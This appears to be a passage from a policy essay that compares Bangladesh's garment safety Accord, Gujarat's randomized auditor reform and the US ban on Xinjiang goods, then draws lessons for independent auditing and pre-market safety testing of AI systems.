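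The directive would do little here even if it covered the largest model developers, because it applies mainly upstream. A developer would have to consider the people who label its training data but not the clinic's patients, since downstream the directive covers only the distribution, transport and storage of goods. The German truck driver could complain to a large customer that was legally required to listen. A patient who got bad advice from the booking assistant would need a similar route to the developer, and neither the directive nor the cloud contracts provide one.

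## Factory safety in Bangladesh and forced labor in Xinjiang: two stricter regimes

The European laws let each company decide how to investigate its suppliers and what to do about the problems it finds. Two other regimes leave companies much less choice. In Bangladesh, clothing brands signed a contract that put factory inspections under an independent inspector and required the brands to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. In the United States, customs officers turn away goods linked to the Chinese region of Xinjiang unless the importer proves that they were made without forced labor.

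### Rana Plaza and the Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers (Boudreau, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*). At least two of the factories in the building had passed private audits of working conditions, but nobody had asked the auditors to check whether the building was sound.

The agreement that followed, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), was a binding contract between clothing companies and trade unions, and it applied only to companies that chose to sign. By early July 2013, 67 companies had signed, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013). Unions and companies had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, provided a neutral chair.

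Each company helped pay for a shared inspection program in proportion to the volume of clothing it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. The steering committee appointed a safety inspector who could not also work for a company, a union or a factory. The committee could not normally interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports. A factory that supplied ten of the brands could have one inspection for all of them.

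The inspector had two weeks to send a written report to the factory's managers, the workers' representatives and the brands, and at most six weeks to publish it with any repair plan. The program also published a list of all the factories but didn't show which brands bought from each one, so anyone could read about a building's hazards while companies could keep their suppliers confidential.

Repairs had mandatory deadlines. If a factory refused to take part, the brands buying from it had to warn it and, if that failed, stop buying from it. The brands also had to agree on commercial terms that made repairs affordable for the factories, or help in another way, such as with loans. They promised to keep ordering at least as much as before from their main suppliers for two years, as long as this was commercially viable and the factories met their requirements. If a factory closed for repairs,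 the brands had to require it to keep paying its workers for up to six months.

A union that thought a brand was breaking the Accord could complain to the steering committee and then go to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the decision. Two global unions brought arbitration cases against two brands in 2016. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for factory repairs. The Accord's inspector decided which repairs a factory needed, whereas the French court that ruled against La Poste let the company choose its own precautions.

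The Accord reports that by 2018 its engineers had inspected more than 1,600 factories, and that the factories had fixed about 85 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections. Completed repairs, such as new fire doors, are better evidence of safety than written policies. But these figures do not show how many repairs the factories would have made anyway because of international attention to the industry. The program continues under later contracts. International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* describes the most recent one, which brands and unions negotiated in November 2023.

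### A randomized trial of safety committees

The strongest evidence on worker safety comes from the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a rival to the Accord. Several American retailers refused to sign the Accord because it included unions and subjected brands to binding arbitration, and they formed the Alliance instead. Its 29 member companies bought from 600 to 700 factories. If a factory failed to comply with the Alliance's programs, every member stopped buying from it. The Alliance suspended 179 factories in this way over five and a half years.

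Bangladeshi law requires factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers, but few factories obeyed. Boudreau studied 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers and randomly chose 41 where the Alliance would enforce the law first. At each of these, the Alliance trained committee members, approved a plan of action and checked for six months that the committee was carrying it out. Enforcement at the other 43 was delayed until the study was over.

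Boudreau measured the results in standard deviations, which express a change relative to how much factories differ from one another. Compliance with the committee law rose by 0.22 standard deviations, and a combined measure of safety conditions and awareness rose by 0.16. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by about 15 percent. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, mostly minor ones. This was probably because workers had become more willing to report them, so the injury registers alone would have made the committees look harmful.

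The gains went mainly to factories that were already well managed. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. A few months after the intensive checks ended, compliance was still higher, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant. No worker died in an accident at any of the 84 factories during the trial, which was too small to measure an effect on deaths.

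Boudreau found no evidence that the committees reduced wages or employment. But committees cost far less than strengthening a building, so this result does not show how the Accord's structural repairs affected pay and jobs. Earlier studies that Boudreau cites found mixed effects from foreign buyers' pressure on suppliers. Campaigns against Nike, Adidas and Reebok led to large wage increases in Indonesia with no significant effect on employment. In Costa Rica, enforcement by multinational companies raised the earnings of suppliers' workers but reduced the suppliers' sales and employment. A study of Gap's code of conduct found that factories improved compliance after a failed audit if they also risked losing orders, which supports the Accord's rule on dropping suppliers.

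### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Accord, factories neither chose nor paid their inspector, whereas in many private audits they do both, and an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when plants no longer choose or pay their auditors. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly audit.

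Gujarat already had rules against collusion. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their license for false reports. But plants could buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

The experiment covered 473 plants. A randomly chosen half of them entered a new system with four parts:

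- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the readings. Auditors knew there was a 20 percent chance of a check.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system reduced that to about 6 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. Their skills and character were the same at both, so the difference came from the system.

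Pollution at the plants in the new system then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an honest report. Honest audits might have reduced pollution much less if nobody had acted on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. A regulator that copied only the random assignment might not get the same result.

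### The presumption against goods from Xinjiang

Even an honest auditor needs access to the workplace. In Xinjiang, Chinese authorities assign Uyghurs and members of other minorities to jobs through state labor programs, and workers who complain risk punishment. *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, an August 2025 review from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that forced labor imposed by a government is resistant to audits and inspections. Congress therefore chose a rule that does not depend on them.

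The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022, presumes that goods involve forced labor if any part of them was made in Xinjiang or came from a company on a government blacklist called the Entity List. A shirt sewn in Vietnam falls under the law if its cotton grew in Xinjiang. To overcome the presumption, an importer needs "clear and convincing evidence", according to *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Statistics* from Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that enforces the law. This presumption applies before the goods reach a shop, whereas the EU's presumptions of defect in product liability help someone who has already been hurt.

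*New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) describes the process under guidance CBP issued in June 2026. An importer can show that the goods have no link to Xinjiang or a listed company, or it can accept the link and try to prove that nobody was forced to work. If CBP only suspects a link, the importer has 30 days to respond. If CBP has established one, it excludes the goods, and the importer has 180 days to protest the exclusion, destroy the goods or ship them elsewhere. Sworn statements and redacted records are unlikely to be enough. CBP may also use isotopic testing to look for chemical traces of where a material came from.

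A missing record from a single supplier can undermine an importer's whole attempt to overcome the presumption. If a product has n suppliers and each has complete records with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that the file is complete is

P = qⁿ

With 20 suppliers and a 95 percent chance for each, P is only about 36 percent. The law therefore puts the most pressure on products with long, complicated supply chains, even if they contain nothing from Xinjiang.

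### What customs officers stopped

*CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard* (Miller, 2026) reports that CBP had reviewed more than 18,000 shipments worth $3.81 billion by January 2026. The share of shipments released has fallen sharply. CBP's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Statistics* (2023) show that officers had released 2,724 of the first 6,315 shipments, or 43 percent, and denied entry to 2,547. In fiscal year 2025, they stopped about 7,325 and released only about 6.5 percent, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Officers may have become better at picking out suspicious goods, or importers may have given up more often. CBP's figures don't show which, because they don't indicate whether an importer proved that the goods had no link to Xinjiang or overcame the presumption. Totals from different years may also not match exactly, because CBP revised its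 public statistics in 2026, according to GHY's *CBP Revamps Forced Labor Website and Updates UFLPA Dashboard*.

Enforcement has been uneven. The figures below come from a letter by DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi (2025) and other Democratic members of Congress, who complained about the decline in enforcement.

| Period | Shipments stopped per month |
|---|---:|
| 2023 | 334 |
| 2024 | 383 |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | 1,062 |
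| April to August 2025 | 224 |

The letter correctly describes the last change as a more than fourfold reduction, but the winter figure was unusually high. The 2025 low was about 42 percent below the 2024 average. The decline began when the government introduced broad tariffs, which may have taken up customs officers' time.

In June the US government issued new import bans under an older forced labor law, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026). In July it added 43 companies to the Entity List, the first additions since January 2025, bringing the total to 187, according to *US bars imports from 43 more companies over China's alleged forced labor* (2026). It added three Chinese genomics companies in October, Newsroom America reported.

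### How companies changed their supply chains

The ban made companies trace materials that they had previously bought without asking where they came from. After officers began detaining vinyl flooring in March 2023, flooring imports fell by 48 percent from a year earlier, and American companies moved their purchases away from Xinjiang. In 2022, researchers publicly linked a German carmaker to a supplier, but the carmaker told CBP that its cars contained a part from that supplier only after the government listed the supplier in December 2023. The carmaker replaced the part while the cars waited in port. CSIS reasonably concludes from such cases that detentions and listings change companies' behavior more than published research or the mere existence of the law.

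Tomato paste allows a rough comparison between markets with and without a ban. The BBC tested products sold as Italian in the United States, Britain and the EU. It found Chinese tomatoes in some of the British and European products but in none of the American ones. Supply chain records traced the tomatoes to Xinjiang.

The effect on clothing is harder to measure. *How Has the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA) Affected U.S. Apparel Import?* (Lu and Delaye, 2024) uses trade data from 2010 to 2023 to estimate how imports of cotton clothing changed after the law, allowing for total clothing imports, the pandemic and other factors. It estimates that yearly imports fell by about 350 million square meters from China, 81 million from Vietnam, 51 million from Bangladesh and 20 million from a group of mainly Central American countries. The declines outside China could mean that buyers worried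 about Chinese cotton in clothes sewn elsewhere. But the study has only two years of data after the law passed, and both were unusual years for the clothing trade, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

### Where the goods went

Much of the trade moved instead of stopping, as some of the mineral trade did after Section 1502. An importer whose goods CBP blocks may legally send them to another country. A customs official told International Trade Today (2022) that importers had done this with many of the first detained shipments and that CBP did not restrict where the goods went. Anti-Slavery International's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act one year on* warns that countries without a ban risk becoming a dumping ground for blocked goods. The EU's ban on goods made with forced labor, which starts to apply in 2027, could close part of this gap.

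Manufacturers can also split their production by market. The largest Chinese makers of solar panels have set up separate lines that use non-Chinese polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar cells, for panels they sell to the United States. Xinjiang's share of global capacity to make solar-grade polysilicon fell from about 41 percent in 2021 to about 25 percent in 2025. But its share of China's production of the cruder silicon used to make polysilicon rose to 53 percent. Buyers scrutinized polysilicon more closely than the cruder silicon.

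Some banned material probably still reaches American shops. Turkistan Times' *China Uses Digital Trade Network to Erode Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* summarizes a May 2026 analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. It reports that the American market's exposure to prohibited cotton has returned to its pre-ban level, while logistics networks make the cotton's origin harder to trace. If that is right, some of the early fall in Xinjiang cotton entering that market was temporary.

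### Conditions in Xinjiang

There is no good evidence that the ban has reduced forced labor in Xinjiang. The Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region (2026) reports 3.2 million state labor transfers in 2023. *Unprecedented Whistleblower Testimony from Inside China's Police Apparatus Confirms Xinjiang Forced Labor*, from the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, reports a record 3.4 million in 2025. Both organizations campaign against the Chinese government's policies. The figures count transfers, so a worker moved twice is counted twice, and they do not show how many people would have refused if they could. Still, they do not indicate that the program is shrinking.

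The foundation also reports that Xinjiang's direct exports to the United States, Canada, Britain and the EU rose by 465 percent while Ma Xingrui was the region's Communist Party secretary, from December 2021 to July 2025. This figure combines countries with and without a ban, so it is a poor measure of how well the American law kept goods out.

CSIS rightly objects to judging the law by whether forced labor has ended, since nobody says that laws against murder fail because murders still happen. But a law against murder should at least make murder rarer, and the transfer figures suggest that forced labor has become more common. CSIS has a stronger argument that the ban hurts the companies it targets. Ma himself said in March 2025 that the sanctions were one of the biggest challenges to Xinjiang's development. But the state can absorb such losses. An earlier round of American sanctions reduced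 the market value of companies controlled by a state conglomerate in Xinjiang by an estimated $129 million, and the conglomerate then received cheaper loans, lower taxes and larger subsidies.

### Who pays for missing information

The Accord and the import ban deal with the same gap in knowledge in opposite ways. The Accord's brands paid for information once and shared it, and workers could read the reports on their own factories. Under the import ban, each importer pays for its own investigation and has little reason to publish the result. An importer that can't find out whether its goods were made with forced labor loses the shipment, even if no forced labor was used.

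The Xinjiang import ban reaches more companies than the Bangladesh Accord because it applies to every importer and needs no cooperation from suppliers or a foreign government. The Accord depended on brands willing to sign and factories willing to admit inspectors, but it could make an unsafe factory safer while the workers kept their jobs. An importer that leaves Xinjiang protects itself and its customers, but the workers there remain under the same authorities.

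### Inspectors at every layer of an AI system

An AI version of the Accord would need inspectors with access to the whole supply chain, since the clinic's assistant gave its dangerous answer because of how the model and the instructions combined. They would need the developer's test results, the cloud platform's record of which model version was running, the software firm's instructions, and a sample of the clinic's conversations with patients' names removed. They could then ask the finished assistant about ibuprofen and warfarin, changing one instruction at a time to find out what caused the bad answer.

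The companies could pay into a common fund in proportion to their AI revenue, so that a small software firm would not have to pay for its own audit. The inspectors could publish the assistant's failures without revealing its instructions, much as the Accord published a factory's hazards without naming its customers.

Enforcing repairs would be harder. Clothing brands could insist on them because the factories depended on their orders. A cloud platform has similar power over the software firm and could suspend service until the firm added a filter for questions about medicines. Very few customers have such power over a leading model developer, so an agreement would work only if developers signed it too, or if a law required them to take part. The agreement would also need someone with the standing and money to take a company to arbitration, as the unions did. Patients have no union, so a patients'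 association or a health workers' union could sign on their behalf.

AI systems would also need more frequent inspections than buildings, because a model can change overnight. In other respects, an AI system is easier to check than a factory, because a second tester can send the same requests to the same stored version of a model, whereas a plant's pollution varies from day to day. The Gujarat system would therefore work well for AI. A regulator could assign the testers, pay them from the common fund and have other testers repeat a fifth of their tests.

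### Barred until shown to be safe

The other approach would keep an AI product off the market until its maker had shown that it was safe. The EU AI Act will do something like this for high-risk systems, but it will let many providers do the assessment themselves. That gives them an even stronger conflict of interest than a Gujarat plant that hired its own auditor.

A general presumption that AI products are unsafe would be almost impossible to overcome. Cotton either grew in Xinjiang or it did not, and good records can settle the matter. An assistant that has answered a thousand questions safely may fail on the next one. A workable rule would have to name a safety property and an acceptable failure rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that an assistant fails less often than a rate p, a tester needs about n requests in a row without a failure, where

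n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The software firm would need about 3,000 test questions with no failures to show that the clinic's assistant gives dosage advice in response to fewer than one in 1,000 medical questions. The test is practical for a single safety property, but the questions must resemble what patients really ask, and the result is no longer valid when the model or the instructions change. Nobody could run such a test for every use of a general-purpose model.

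The rule would also require the software firm to supply evidence that only its suppliers have, such as proof of which model version was running. One small firm can't make a developer provide this, but every firm selling to clinics would need the same evidence, and a developer that refused would lose all of them as customers. Importers' demands put similar pressure on yarn and polysilicon producers. A developer might also respond as the solar manufacturers did, by selling a fully documented version of its model in regulated markets and an undocumented one to everyone else.
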